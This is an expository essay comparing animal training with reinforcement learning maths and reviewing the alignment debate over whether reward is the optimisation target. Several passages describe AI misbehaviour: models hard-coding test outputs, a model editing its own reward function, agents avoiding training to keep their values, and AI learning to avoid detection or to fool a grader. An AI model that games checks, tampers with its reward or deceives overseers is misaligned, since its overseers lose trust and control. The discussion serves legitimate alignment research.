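# Whether teaching an agent a behaviour requires an exact reward function

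## Reward, behaviour and the question in dispute

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program learns by trial and error. After the program acts, it receives a number called a reward, and an algorithm adjusts the program so that actions with high rewards become more common. Much of the vocabulary comes from the psychology of animal learning, which has studied since the 1890s how an action's consequences affect how often an animal repeats it. The two fields give different impressions of what a teacher has to know. Reinforcement learning textbooks treat the reward as the definition of the task, so any error in the reward is an error in the goal. Animal trainers teach complicated behaviour with food, toys and timing, and they rarely have a formula for the result they want.

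Sitting is one of the simplest behaviours to teach a dog. In *Effectiveness of marker training for detection dogs* (Lazarowski, Rogers and colleagues, 2025), a study at Auburn University, a professional trainer taught 28 young Labrador retrievers to sit so that they could later use the posture to signal a smell. The researchers had to define a sit, and they chose "hindquarters touching the ground" within three seconds of the spoken command, with no lure and no second command. A dog passed once it did this in eight out of ten tries. The definition leaves out how long the dog stays down, which way it faces and whether it is paying attention.

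The trainer repeatedly rewarded sits that the written standard would have failed. Early on, the trainer held a ball over the dog's head or stepped towards the dog, so that it rocked back into a sit, and then gave it the ball. The trainer also rewarded unprompted sits, and introduced the spoken command only when the dog was already sitting reliably. The dogs still learned to sit and went on to scent work.

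In *The click is not the trick*, Gilchrist, Gunter and colleagues (2021) ran a similar exercise with untrained shelter puppies and a stricter rule. A puppy first had to sit for one second in a marked zone to earn a hot dog reward. Three successes in a row raised the required time by three seconds, and two failures in a row lowered it by three. Of the 110 puppies, 13 never sat in the zone for even one second in the 25 minutes allowed, so the trainer had nothing to reward even though the rule was clear.

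### The vocabulary

A learner's *policy* is its current rule for choosing actions, given as a probability for each action in each situation. A puppy on its first day might have a policy of mostly wandering, often sniffing and occasionally sitting. (For an animal this is a simplification, but a useful one.) A *reward function* is a rule that assigns a number to what the learner does or to the state it reaches. The *return* is the sum of rewards over time, usually with later rewards counting for less:

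$$G = r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots$$

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. Suppose a program must cross a grid to a goal square and receives −1 for every step until it arrives. With γ = 1, its return is minus the number of steps, so the policy with the highest return takes the shortest path. Most reinforcement learning algorithms search for a policy with a high expected return.

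The *target behaviour* is what the trainer wants the learner to do, whether or not any reward function describes it. The *repertoire* is the set of behaviours the learner already produces, or would produce with little training, together with how likely each one is. Psychologists use the word in much the same way. Donoso, Packheiser and colleagues (2021) describe animals modifying their "behavioral repertoire" through the consequences of what they do, in *Emergence of complex dynamics of choice due to repeated exposures to extinction*.

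The review *Working Dog Training for the Twenty-First Century* defines reinforcement as a consequence that makes a behaviour more probable in future, and punishment as one that makes it less probable. "Positive" and "negative" mean only that the consequence adds or removes something. A handler who stops pulling on the lead when the dog sits is using negative reinforcement, which people often confuse with punishment. Some researchers would drop the positive/negative distinction. Because reinforcement is defined by its effect, a piece of hot dog is a reinforcer only for an animal whose behaviour it strengthens. Gilchrist and colleagues removed any puppy that would not eat the hot dog. In reinforcement learning, the designer chooses the reward number in advance, and whether it strengthens any behaviour depends on the learning algorithm.

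When a response stops bringing a reward, the animal gradually gives it up, a process called extinction. The behaviour remains in the animal's repertoire. *Exploring the cognitive and motor functions of the basal ganglia*, a review of brain models, describes how an extinguished response usually returns much faster than it was first learned once the rewards resume. *Context-induced relapse after extinction versus punishment* reports that an animal that learned a response in one setting and lost it in another tends to show it again on returning to the original setting. The same happens when experimenters suppress the response with punishment, for example by adding a shock while still delivering food. A trainer who sees a behaviour drop to zero therefore learns more about how likely it currently is in that setting than about what the animal is ready to do elsewhere.

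### How a reward changes a policy

The simplest algorithm that turns rewards into changes of policy is REINFORCE, which dates from 1992. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the basis of PPO and GRPO, two algorithms that developers widely use to train language models after their initial training on text.

Take a single situation with a few possible actions. The learner keeps a score for each action, and a higher score means a higher probability. (Each probability is proportional to *e* raised to the score.) The learner picks an action *a* at random according to its policy π and receives a reward *r*. The algorithm then raises the score of *a* by α·*r*·(1 − π(*a*)), where α is the step size, and lowers the score of every other action *b* by α·*r*·π(*b*). If the reward is zero, nothing moves. Averaging over all the actions the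 learner might have picked gives the expected push on each score, in the form that Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, use:

$$\text{expected push on } a = \alpha \cdot \pi(a) \cdot \big(r(a) - \bar{r}\big)$$

Here r̄ is the average reward under the current policy. The bracket compares an action's reward with this average, so a reward of 0.1 strengthens an action when the average is 0.05 and weakens it when the average is 0.5. The factor π(*a*) appears because the learner receives rewards only for actions it takes.

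The formula is a poor model of a dog in one respect. If every reward drops to zero, every bracket is zero too and the policy does not change, whereas a dog gradually stops doing what is no longer rewarded. Explaining this extinction requires another assumption, perhaps that a dog always has other things to do that are rewarding in themselves.

Suppose a learner does A with probability 0.9, B with probability 0.099 and C with probability 0.001, and the trainer wants C. The table gives the expected change in each score, in multiples of the step size, under two reward functions.

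| Action | Probability | Only C earns 1 | B and C both earn 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | −0.0009 | −0.09 |
| B | 0.099 | −0.0001 | +0.0891 |
| C | 0.001 | +0.0010 | +0.0009 |

Rewarding only C specifies exactly what the trainer wants, and it produces a push on C of about 0.001. Rewarding B as well produces a push on B of about 0.089, some 89 times larger. These averages make the exact reward look slightly better than it is, because the learner needs 1,000 tries on average to produce its first C. If the algorithm updates after batches of 100 tries, about 90% of the early batches contain no C, and with right-or-wrong rewards, as Huang and colleagues point out, the estimated gradient is then zero. Most early batches therefore leave the learner unchanged, and an occasional one changes it abruptly.

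So rare behaviour is slow to learn, even from a perfect reward. Rewarding B first does not solve this if B and C keep earning the same reward. Under the expected updates, C's probability rises at first, to about 0.0017, because A loses probability and both other actions gain some of it. But as B continues to gain, C's probability falls. It is back to roughly 0.001 by the time B reaches 0.9, and then shrinks towards zero, which leaves the learner further from the target than when it started, even though it earns almost the maximum reward.

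The three-score model includes no connection between B and C that would make B a step towards C. If C is a better version of B, a learner that does B more often may also stumble on C more often. Animal trainers rely on this when they reward successive approximations, a method they call shaping. But whether it happens depends on how the learner's behaviours are related, which someone has to check.

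Mei and colleagues show more cleanly that the starting point matters, because they use the same reward function in two runs and it ranks the actions correctly. Their learner has three actions, with rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1, and starts by choosing the worst one 94% of the time. In the first run, it initially chooses the best action 5% of the time and the second-best 1%, and after 100 updates it has nearly finished learning to choose the best. The second run swaps those two figures. The second-best action then has the larger initial gradient (about 0.038, against 0.009 for the best), so the learner comes to favour it and needs more than 7,000 updates to move away from it.

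Mei and colleagues prove that, with exact gradients, this kind of update eventually reaches the best action from any starting policy that gives every action some chance. This can take a very long time, even from a good start. Huang and colleagues construct a problem in which the learner initially gives the best response at least one time in six. Average reward then rises at every step of training while the best response becomes exponentially rare, and the learner needs exponentially many updates to recover. Their calculation also uses exact gradients, so none of this is due to sampling luck. They deliberately built the problem as a worst case, but they expect the same thing to happen in messier practical training.

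### Two views and three questions

On the *specification view*, reliable teaching needs a reward function that captures the target precisely, because a capable learner will find whatever the function leaves out. In the lecture *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, Knox says that a perfectly aligned reward function ranks outcomes, and gambles over outcomes, in the same order as the person it serves. Seven of the nine published reward functions for self-driving cars that Knox and his co-workers could test fail this standard badly, since they score crashing halfway through a drive above leaving the car parked. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy argue in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* that one common source of such errors is that people reward what they believe will lead to the goal as well as the goal itself.

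On the *repertoire view*, success depends mainly on how close the learner's repertoire already is to the target, and on the trainer correcting the feedback as the learner changes. Part of this view comes from the alignment researcher Alex Turner, who argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* that reward "chisels cognitive grooves into an agent" and is poorly understood as a statement of what is good. On this view, a rough reward can work well as long as it strengthens the right things at the right time.

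People who argue about these views often run three questions together.

The Auburn dogs suggest that teaching a dog to sit does not require an exact reward function. A lured sit earned the ball in the first sessions but did not count later, and in the puppy study a four-second sit earned food at one stage and nothing at the next. These changes make it hard for a defender of the specification view to argue that the trainer had an exact function in mind but never wrote it down. No fixed rule about the dog's action alone fits the rewards, although a rule that also took in the dog's recent record would. Sitting is also an easy behaviour to teach, and the trainer was watching every trial. Whether people can use an equally loose reward for driving a car is a separate question.

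Much of the disagreement over whether an exact reward is sufficient is about how many tries the learner gets and how likely the target behaviour is at the outset. In the A/B/C example, the reward for C alone is exact, yet the learner makes no progress for a long time, and 13 puppies made no progress at all. The convergence proof, however, guarantees success given exact gradients and unlimited time.

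Whether an exact reward function is needed may depend on whether the agent is in a training situation or a new one. A trainer can reward only what happens during training. If two policies act identically in every training situation, they earn the same return under every possible reward function, and making the function more exact cannot change that. The Auburn dogs learned to sit in an empty room with a tiled floor, and the researchers later ran open-area searches to see whether the scent work carried over to a new setting. If a sloppy reward produced an excellent sit in the training room, exactness was unnecessary in that room. What the dog will do in a field depends on what else it learned while learning to sit.

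## Choosing what the reward is for: stating the goal or strengthening behaviour

A trainer who gives a dog a ball for rocking back into a sit may see the ball as a judgement that the dog did something good, or just as a way to make that movement more frequent. In an easy lesson, both views lead to much the same training, but a trainer who treats the ball as a judgement has to be more careful about when to give it. A trainer who uses the ball only to strengthen behaviour needs to worry about a mistaken reward only if it strengthens something the trainer will later regret.

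### The case for stating the goal exactly

The standard textbook, by Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, defines reinforcement learning as learning how to act "so as to maximize a numerical reward signal". In 2021 David Silver, Sutton and two co-authors hypothesised that maximising reward is enough to produce the abilities people associate with intelligence, including perception, language and social skill.

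Convergence theorems give this picture some mathematical support. They state conditions under which a learning algorithm must arrive at a policy with the highest possible return. Value iteration is a simple example. It keeps a table with an estimated return for every state *s*, and on each sweep it replaces each estimate with the best that any action *a* offers:

$$V(s) \leftarrow \max_a \big[\, r(s,a) + \gamma V(s') \,\big]$$

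Here *s′* is the state that the action leads to. Suppose γ = 0.9 and a learner stands in a corridor with a reward of 1 one step to its left and a reward of 100 ten steps to its right. Reaching either reward ends the run. For the first nine sweeps, the estimate for the starting square is 1, because going left has the higher value in the table. The value of the large reward spreads one square closer to the start with each sweep. It reaches the start on the tenth sweep, discounted to 100 × 0.9⁹, or about 39, and the learner then goes right.

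So a designer who has put a large reward in the wrong place has reason to worry. *Reward Learning*, a set of Stanford lecture notes (Van Roy, 2025), illustrates the worry with King Midas, who wishes for everything he touches to turn to gold. A genie grants exactly that, and Midas loses his food, his water and his daughter.

The danger also grows with the amount of searching. Suppose one in a thousand of a language model's answers wrongly gets a higher score from an automatic scorer than any honest answer can. A single sampled answer will be one of these 0.1% of the time. The highest-scoring of 100 samples will be one about 10% of the time, and the highest-scoring of 10,000 almost certainly will be. The scorer is equally accurate in all three cases. This is probably the best argument for the specification view, because it means a reward can be right nearly everywhere and still be bad to maximise.

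### Outer and inner alignment

Researchers who think this way often split the problem in two. Evan Hubinger, who helped to introduce the terms, defines *outer alignment* as finding a reward function such that a model optimising for it would be desirable. *Inner alignment* is the problem of making sure that training produces a model that optimises for that function. Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, has described the pair as a two-step strategy of developing an objective that captures what people want, then building a system that pursues only that objective.

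According to Turner's *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems* (2022), Christiano clarified that his standard does not require the reward to match human judgement exactly. It could be enough for the two to correlate in the situations the system can reach, so that the system cannot predict where they will differ and therefore cannot aim for those errors. A better learner can predict more, so a reward that was good enough for a weak system may not be good enough for a strong one.

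Steven Byrnes, a researcher who works on the safety of brain-like AI, uses the terms a little differently in *Reward Function Design* (2025). For Byrnes, outer misalignment means that the reward function rewards behaviour the programmer did not want or penalises behaviour the programmer wanted. Inner misalignment, also called goal misgeneralisation, arises because a system that plans ahead usually judges its plans by a learned estimate of their value, which can differ from the reward in unfamiliar situations.

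Byrnes's clearest example is a person who refuses an addictive drug for fear of getting addicted. The drug would produce a lot of reward in the brain, but the person rejects it on the basis of a learned valuation, before that reward can have any effect. Some people already addicted to opioids go further and take naltrexone, which in effect edits their own reward function. Most of us would approve of that, but a programmer whose AI edited its reward function in the same way might not.

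### What a reward does to a learner

Turner's objection starts from how training works. *Reward is not the optimization target* gives the example of a person who presses a button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin. The update that follows strengthens whatever in the network led to the action, such as recognising rubbish and reaching for it. Nothing in this process requires the network to represent the button. A programmer could even overwrite the reward function after each update and restore it before the next, and the trained network would be the same. Turner suggests replacing the word "reward" with "cognition-updater" to avoid the pleasant associations of "reward".

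The more modest of the two conclusions Turner draws from this is that a reward does not measure how good an outcome is. When a reader of *Some of my disagreements with List of Lethalities* asked how that could be, Turner gave the example of teaching a dog to stand on its hind legs. The trainer rewards the dog for lifting its front paws slightly, although nobody values the paws being briefly off the ground.

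This seems right as a description of shaping. It shows that a reward can teach a behaviour without stating the goal, but stating the goal may still sometimes be better. Turner thinks it sometimes is. In chess, a program can check every win, so he would reward winning and let the algorithm learn how to win.

Turner more boldly predicts that deep reinforcement learning will not generally produce what he calls a reward optimiser, a learner that gets a lot of reward and reliably prefers reward without the task to the task without reward. He illustrates the choice with a person who can have either pizza with no pleasure or the pleasure with no pizza, though he admits in a footnote that most people would probably take the pleasure. In September 2023 he added a note restricting the essay to *model-free policy gradient* methods, such as REINFORCE and PPO, which adjust the policy directly, without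 using a model of the world to plan.

Turner replies that the conditions of the convergence theorems do not hold outside toy problems. If taking a certain drug on the other side of the world would be enormously rewarding, value iteration would eventually send the learner there, but a real learner that never takes the drug gets no update that would make it travel. Likewise, a learner in the corridor that settles early on the small reward to its left may never walk ten steps to the right. Turner adds that an AI that tried every available action at least once would quickly destroy itself.

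### Does training select for pursuing reward?

Turner argues that training policies to earn high reward doesn't especially favour policies that *pursue* reward, because it favours everything that goes along with reward just as strongly. If a learner gets its reward only for reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, then training selects equally for getting reward, reaching the goal and reaching red things. Turner also points out that evolution selected for passing on genes, and that people mostly care about other things.

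Christiano was not convinced, arguing that reward matches success at the task perfectly only if the grader never makes a mistake. When the two differ during training, a policy of doing whatever seems likely to be rewarded will tend to earn more than a policy of trying to do the task, and Christiano expects gradient descent to find the reward-seeking policy over time. Turner replied that a higher score is a reason why this should happen, and that he wanted the causal steps by which it would.

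A rough calculation suggests that both are partly right. Treat "aim at the task" and "aim at the reward" as two actions in the softmax model, and suppose grading errors give them rewards of 0.98 and 1, respectively. The expected update always favours aiming at the reward, as Christiano says. If the learner already does that half the time, the update is 0.005 times the step size. If it does so one time in a thousand, the update is about 0.00002 times the step size, or 250 times smaller. Real networks do not contain two separate actions like this, but the example shows why it matters whether the learner already reasons about reward.

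In late 2025 Turner withdrew his argument that reward-seeking thoughts would arrive too late to take hold, and said he now considers direct pursuit of reward more likely than he used to. In 2022 he had pictured a robot that would pick up other motives long before it knew anything about reward. But a language model is trained on a great deal of text about rewards, and about AI systems that pursue them, before reinforcement learning begins.

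A learner may also be able to influence its own training. Turner's example is an agent that has come to seek raspberries, after a reward of 1 for each, and then comes to a maze with a blueberry worth 100. If the agent foresees that getting the blueberry would turn it into a blueberry-seeker, it may stay out of the maze, and then the algorithm never gets the experience that would change the agent. One commenter thought this made little sense, because an agent that can predict the effects of an update can surely predict the reward of 100 too. The commenter was willing to bet that EfficientZero, an algorithm that plans with a learned model, would take the blueberry. Another replied that the agent acts on its learned values, which need not match the reward. People who avoid drugs show that this kind of avoidance can happen, at least in brains. Nobody in the exchange tested the idea on an algorithm.

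### Learners that plan

The pseudonymous writer Gwern considers Turner's model-free case narrow and largely obsolete. The standard counterexample is AlphaZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind. Before each move, AlphaZero searches through possible continuations, guided by a neural network that estimates how good each position is. Gwern argues that AlphaZero obviously optimises its reward, which depends only on who wins. Enough search corrects errors in the network's estimates. Programs of this kind also sacrifice pieces or territory when they are ahead, because the margin of victory doesn't affect the reward.

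Turner responds that the search mostly maximises the network's estimates, which come from training. He would concede if most of the program's strength came from searching over the actual reward. Gwern regards the network as a cache of what the search would have found, and thinks it absurd to say that a function stops computing something because someone added a cache.

In Go it hardly matters who is right, since the estimate and the reward concern the same thing. It would matter more if the reward were faulty. A system that searches over the reward function itself can find an error that never came up in training, as the person sampling 10,000 answers does. One that searches over a learned estimate will exploit the flaws in that estimate, which may include the reward's errors if the learner came across them or something like them. So it is much more reasonable to demand an exact reward for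 direct search than for a policy that only acts on what past rewards have strengthened.

Gwern gives another example, in which a model-free algorithm produces a policy that responds to reward. A learner repeatedly chooses between two levers, only one of which pays. A simple network trained with REINFORCE learns to pull the left lever every time. If the payoffs are then swapped, it keeps pulling left until a lot of further training changes its behaviour. But a network that has a memory and receives its reward history as an input can learn to detect a swap, if the payoffs sometimes swap during training. After a swap, it pulls the wrong lever perhaps five times and then switches, even with its weights frozen.

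This refutes any general claim that policies trained with REINFORCE do not base their actions on reward. It is less clear that the network is a reward optimiser by Turner's definition. The whole task in this game is to pull the lever that gives reward, so the game does not show what the network would do if doing the task and getting the reward required different actions.

### Does anyone need a reward that is safe to maximise?

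Turner finally argues against what he calls *robust grading*, the search for an objective that a very capable system can safely maximise without limit. Suppose a system is meant to make diamonds, and it chooses plans by how many diamonds an expert would expect from them. If it maximises only the expert's estimate, it has a reason to look for plans that impress the expert but make no diamonds. Turner is 95% confident that objectives of this sort give some inputs higher scores than they should. The designer has therefore built a system that searches for errors in its objective, and must remove every error before the system finds it. Turner would rather use whatever rewards produce a system that aims to make diamonds. Just as a chisel does not have to look like the statue, he says, the rewards do not have to describe the goal.

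He also argues that an exact reward is impossible, because every reward comes from a physical device, and a system that can influence the device can make it produce a bigger number. Penalising tampering does not help much if the penalty lasts for a few steps and the gain lasts for thousands. If he is right, people who expect a powerful AI to maximise its physical reward need to avoid building that kind of AI, because a better reward function would not solve the problem.

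Turner uses people as evidence that there is an alternative. A soldier who throws himself on a grenade is not maximising his future reward. Turner contrasts him with a patient who had an electrode in her thalamus for chronic pain and found stimulating it intensely pleasurable. She spent whole days pressing the button, ignored her husband and children, and developed an open sore on the finger she used. Human reward circuitry is evidently not safe to maximise, and most people turn out tolerably well because they do not maximise it. David Udell, whom Turner quotes, compares robust grading to designing a childhood in which no child, however brilliant, could ever do too well at the wrong thing, and parents manage without such a design.

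Christiano doubts that people are such good evidence, because human brains seem to do a lot besides reinforcement learning from a built-in reward. The human case does show that acceptable values can exist without an ungameable reward, but not how to produce those values in a network.

Other critics said that Turner's own account of how one might train an AI to value diamonds implicitly depends on robust rewards. One commenter distinguished freak inputs, which turn up only if somebody searches for them, from ordinary situations that are new to the grader. For example, the grading software may freeze for a few minutes, somebody may show the AI cubic zirconia by mistake, or the AI may put a diamond where the grader cannot see it. If the grader consistently gets such cases wrong, the commenter argued, the AI will learn to value something close but not identical to diamonds. Turner answered that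 only the rewards the AI actually receives can affect it, not those the function would give in other situations. He also asked which difficult situations need the right reward, a question the exchange did not settle.

It narrowed the dispute a good deal. The commenter was asking for a reward function that is correct on the experiences training is likely to produce, which is a much weaker requirement than correctness for every conceivable plan. Turner agrees that, all else equal, it is better to reward good behaviour and penalise bad behaviour.

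Turner also came close to agreeing with Hubinger. In *Inner and outer alignment*, Turner imagines a person who watches an AI through one-way glass and rewards it for reaching a gold coin at the end of a maze. An AI with a convincing enough video display could fool this person. But if training has produced an AI that seeks gold coins, it has no reason to use the display, so it does no harm that the person can be fooled. Hubinger grants this in principle, in a dialogue he accepted as a reasonable account of his views. He expects the designer will need more rewards in practice, to rule out silver coins and perhaps deception during training.

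One reader accepted the chisel comparison but argued that it makes the problem harder, because designers have less control than they thought if rewards do not determine what a system values. Turner does not really have an answer. He concedes that people control reward functions far better than what a network learns from them, and he calls predicting how a network will generalise the central unsolved problem. In 2022 he wrote that he would become more pessimistic if his approach had not led to new, experimentally confirmed insights within about a year.

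### Byrnes on designing reward functions

Byrnes agrees with Turner that outer and inner alignment probably do not have two separate solutions, but he has called for a research field devoted to reward functions. He differs from Turner partly because he has another kind of learner in mind. He expects future AI to resemble the brain, planning with a model of the world and learning continually from reward. In such a system, the reward function is a tiny part of the code but has a huge influence. If AlphaZero were rewarded for losing instead of winning, it would become superb at losing. By Byrnes's estimate, a 300-page textbook on reinforcement learning has a few paragraphs on what the reward should be, and the rest is about how to maximise it.

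Byrnes worries most about an error that careful wording cannot remove. A designer may want to penalise lying and stealing, but the reward function can penalise only the lies and thefts it detects, so it also teaches the system not to get caught. *Reward Function Design* calls a reward function "behaviourist" if it depends only on outward behaviour and the state of the world, and Byrnes argues that all such functions will eventually produce AI that feigns cooperation. He thinks human social rewards work differently because they depend partly on what a person is thinking. For example, someone can get a small reward just from imagining a friend's approval. An AI version would presumably have to read the learner's internal states, and Byrnes admits he does not know what the right function would be.

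This is a strong claim about nearly every reward function in the literature, and it rests on an argument about systems that nobody has built yet. But it identifies a problem that the specification view tends to leave out. A function can state the goal exactly and still fail because the trainer cannot observe whether the learner has met it.

Byrnes also describes a dilemma over how long to train. The more closely training fits a learner's motives to a flawed reward, the more the learner will exploit the flaws. If the designer stops earlier, the motives depend on the chance order of events in training, and it is hard to predict how they will extend to new situations. This complicates Turner's case, because a rough reward that works well early in training may become harmful if the designer leaves it running.

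### Reward hacking and the word "target"

By 2025, language models were often passing programming tests by unintended means, for example by writing the expected outputs into the code. Gwern and others took this as evidence that reward is the target after all. Turner replied in December 2025 that "reward hacking" covers both specification gaming, in which a system finds an unintended way to earn reward, and trying to increase the reward signal for its own sake. His essay had been about the second, and he saw little sign of it. When Anthropic tried to lead a model gradually towards editing its own reward function, the model did so in only 8 of 33,000 trials. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) similarly distinguishes rote tricks, such as hard-coding answers, from motives directed at reward itself.

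The distinction defends the 2022 essay fairly well, but it doesn't much help a programmer who wanted working code and didn't get it because the reward was inexact, whatever the model's motive was. Turner also acknowledges that a model might choose actions for the sake of reward without tampering, and that nobody has a reliable test for this. A model that writes about getting a higher reward may just mean doing well.

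Some of the disagreement is only about the word "target". Turner recounts questioning Yoshua Bengio after a talk in which Bengio presented reinforcement learning as producing reward maximisers. A reader suggested that Bengio meant what training searches for, while Turner meant what the finished policy pursues. Turner was fairly sure that Bengio meant the policy, but other people do confuse the two. Nobody disputes that REINFORCE moves a policy towards higher expected reward. Gwern and Turner can agree about every line of code a model wrote to cheat on a test and still disagree about whether to say that it was optimising reward.

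Other disagreements are about facts rather than wording, such as whether imperfect grading leads a learner to guide itself by reward across many different tasks, and how many grading errors an AI could experience and still come to value diamonds. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025) puts the main arguments about AI motives into a single causal diagram, which can be used to ask which motives training would favour. A follow-up, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, explains that such questions are hard to settle by watching training, because different motives can produce identical behaviour there but radically different results in deployment.

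Turner has at least said what would prove his prediction wrong. Someone would have to show that ordinary reinforcement learning had produced a system that, without being told to maximise reward, chooses a higher reward signal over completing the task more than 70% of the time in a wide range of settings. The system would also have to try to influence the signal itself, for example by deceiving whatever assigns the reward.

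## Writing the reward: how much the mathematics lets it vary

Most reinforcement learning researchers never have to write a reward function, because they test their algorithms on benchmarks that already have one. Roy (2024) points out in *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that writing one becomes a serious problem when someone applies reinforcement learning to a real task. If any reward function describes a task, infinitely many others describe it equally well, so there is no single exact reward to find, contrary to the specification view.

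The easiest way to get another reward function with the same best policy is to multiply every reward by the same positive number. This multiplies every policy's return by that number, so the policies stay in the same order. Raising a goal's reward from 3 to 300 therefore leaves the best policy unchanged if all other rewards are also multiplied by 100, although the learner may learn at a different speed. In the REINFORCE update, multiplying the rewards by 100 has the same effect as multiplying the step size by 100.

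Adding a constant is riskier. If the task never ends, adding *c* to every reward adds *c*/(1 − γ) to every policy's return, so the ranking of policies stays the same. But if the run stops when the learner reaches a goal, a positive constant can give avoiding the goal a higher return than reaching it. Suppose γ = 0.9 and the learner is two steps from a goal that gives a reward of 3. With an extra reward of 1 on every step, going straight to the goal gives a return of 1 + 0.9 × (1 + 3) = 4.6, while never reaching it gives 10.

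### A bonus that creates a loop

When the only reward is at a distant goal, designers often add a bonus for progress, a practice called *reward shaping*. The classical version keeps this bonus fixed throughout training, whereas an animal trainer's shaping keeps raising the standard. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) describes a learner that trains on the task reward plus the bonus, and a designer who judges the result by the task reward alone.

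Take the same learner, two steps from a goal worth 3, and add 1 only for each step *towards* the goal. Going straight there still earns 4.6. But the learner can also step forward and back for ever, collecting the bonus on every other step:

$$1 + 0.9^2 + 0.9^4 + \dots = \frac{1}{1 - 0.81} \approx 5.26$$

The best policy under this reward never reaches the goal.

In 1998, Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm were training a program to ride a simulated bicycle. They rewarded it for driving towards the goal but did not punish it for driving away, and it rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point. Klassen (2016) quotes their account and gives a simplified version in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a lecture on the theorem that solves this problem. In his version, the agent loses 1 point for each step, gains a bonus of 3 for a step in the right direction,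 and gains 100 for reaching the goal. Without discounting, each trip forward and back adds 1 point, so enough trips add up to more than any fixed reward for reaching the goal.

With discounting, a designer could remove the loop by making the goal more valuable. In the two-step example, anything above about 3.74 is enough. A more general solution is to charge the learner for going backwards, and Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell worked out in 1999 exactly how much to charge. The designer gives every state *s* a number Φ(*s*), called its potential, which is a rough estimate of how promising the state is. For moving from *s* to *s′*, the learner gets an extra reward of

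$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Over a run that passes through states *s*₀, *s*₁, *s*₂ and so on, the discounted extra rewards add up to

$$\big[\gamma\Phi(s_1) - \Phi(s_0)\big] + \big[\gamma^2\Phi(s_2) - \gamma\Phi(s_1)\big] + \big[\gamma^3\Phi(s_3) - \gamma^2\Phi(s_2)\big] + \dots = -\Phi(s_0)$$

Potential-based shaping adds an extra reward of γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*) for each move from state *s* to state *s*′. When these extra rewards are discounted and summed, the positive part of each cancels the negative part of the next. After *T* steps, only γ^*T*Φ(*s_T*) − Φ(*s_0*) is left. The first term shrinks to zero as *T* grows if γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded. The total then depends only on the starting state, not on what the learner does, so the extra rewards cannot change which policy is best.

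In the two-step example, if the potential is minus the distance to the goal, the first step forward earns 0.9 × (−1) + 2 = 1.1, and a step back earns −0.8. The final step earns 1 in addition to the goal's reward of 3.

| Reward | Going straight to the goal | Stepping back and forth for ever |
|---|---|---|
| Goal only | 2.7 | 0 |
| Goal, plus 1 for each step towards it | 4.6 | 5.26 |
| Goal, plus the potential-based bonus | 4.7 | 2.0 |

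The potential adds exactly 2 to both returns, because the learner starts at a potential of −2.

The theorem requires the potential to depend only on the state and stay fixed during training. If the run ends at the goal, the goal's potential must be zero, or the leftover term remains. Giving the goal a potential of −4 in this example would cut the return for going straight to about 1.46, and the loop would again have the higher return. Without discounting, every policy must also be certain to reach an end state eventually. Later researchers extended the guarantee to some potentials that change over time, but Bahrpeyma finds that the theory gives little guidance on how changing bonuses interact with the neural networks and stored experience that modern systems use.

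Course notes from MIT (2022) describe potential-based shaping as the most general safe method for a designer who assumes nothing more about the problem. A designer who knows the environment has more freedom, and *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) identifies the full set of reward changes that preserve the best policies. For example, the simple bonus of 1 per forward step does not change the best policy if the goal is worth 4, because going straight then earns 5.5.

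It still puts some policies below the best one in the wrong order. A learner that waits for one step and then goes straight to the goal earns 4.95, less than one that loops forever and never arrives. So a reward can make the right policy best and still misrank the others. Knox's standard for a perfectly aligned reward is stricter because it requires the whole ranking to be right, which matters when a learner never finds the best policy.

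### What a safe bonus changes

A potential-based bonus is useful because it changes the timing of feedback. Klassen notes that the ideal potential is the return that the best policy would earn from each state. In the example this is 2.7 at the start and 3 one step from the goal. Every correct step then earns a total of 0, while stepping back from the second square brings an immediate loss of 0.57, so the learner does not have to look ahead. A designer who knew these values would have little need to train an agent, but according to the MIT notes a reasonable guess is enough. A bad guess leaves the best policy unchanged but can slow learning. If the potential rose with distance from the goal, for instance, the learner would be penalised for its first step in the right direction.

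Some algorithms, including Q-learning, keep an estimate of the return from each action in each state. In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora proves that such a learner makes the same updates with potential-based bonuses as it would without them if the potentials were added to its initial estimates. For these algorithms, the safe way to improve the reward therefore amounts to giving the learner a better starting point, which is what matters on the repertoire view.

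The effect on REINFORCE is smaller. The lecture notes *Reward Shaping* show that a potential lowers the value of a state and the value of every action in it by the same amount. The expected push on an action depends only on the difference between the action's value and the state's, so the potential doesn't change it. A good potential may make individual updates less noisy, but in the example from the first section it would not have increased the expected push on the rare action C. Bahrpeyma distinguishes whether the altered task has the same solution from whether it is easier to learn, and there is much less theory about the second question.

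### When the designer's own objective is a poor reward

Potential-based shaping starts from the assumption that the task reward is right and must survive. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, drop this assumption. They separate the designer's objective, which they call fitness by analogy with evolution, from the reward that the learner receives. The *optimal reward* for a given learner is

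$$r^* = \arg\max_r \; \mathbb{E}\big[F(h)\big]$$

Here *h* is everything that happens to the learner during its life when it trains on *r*, and *F* is the fitness of that history. The average is over the environments the learner may encounter.

In Singh and colleagues' first experiment, the learner lives on a 6 × 6 grid with food in one corner and water in another. Its fitness rises by one for every step it is not hungry. Water adds nothing to fitness, but a thirsty learner cannot eat. They tried 3,240 reward functions over lives of 75,000 steps. Every function that beat the best reward based only on eating also penalised thirst. The size of the penalty mattered a good deal, and a penalty of about 0.04 gave the best results. Some other functions made water so attractive that the learner was rarely thirsty but didn't eat enough.

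Among the rewards in the experiment that depended only on eating, those that gave exactly zero for being hungry did very poorly. A small negative reward for hunger worked better, even though it leaves the best policy unchanged here because the task never ends. The likely reason is that the learner's estimates start near zero, so a small penalty for everything it tries makes the untried options look better.

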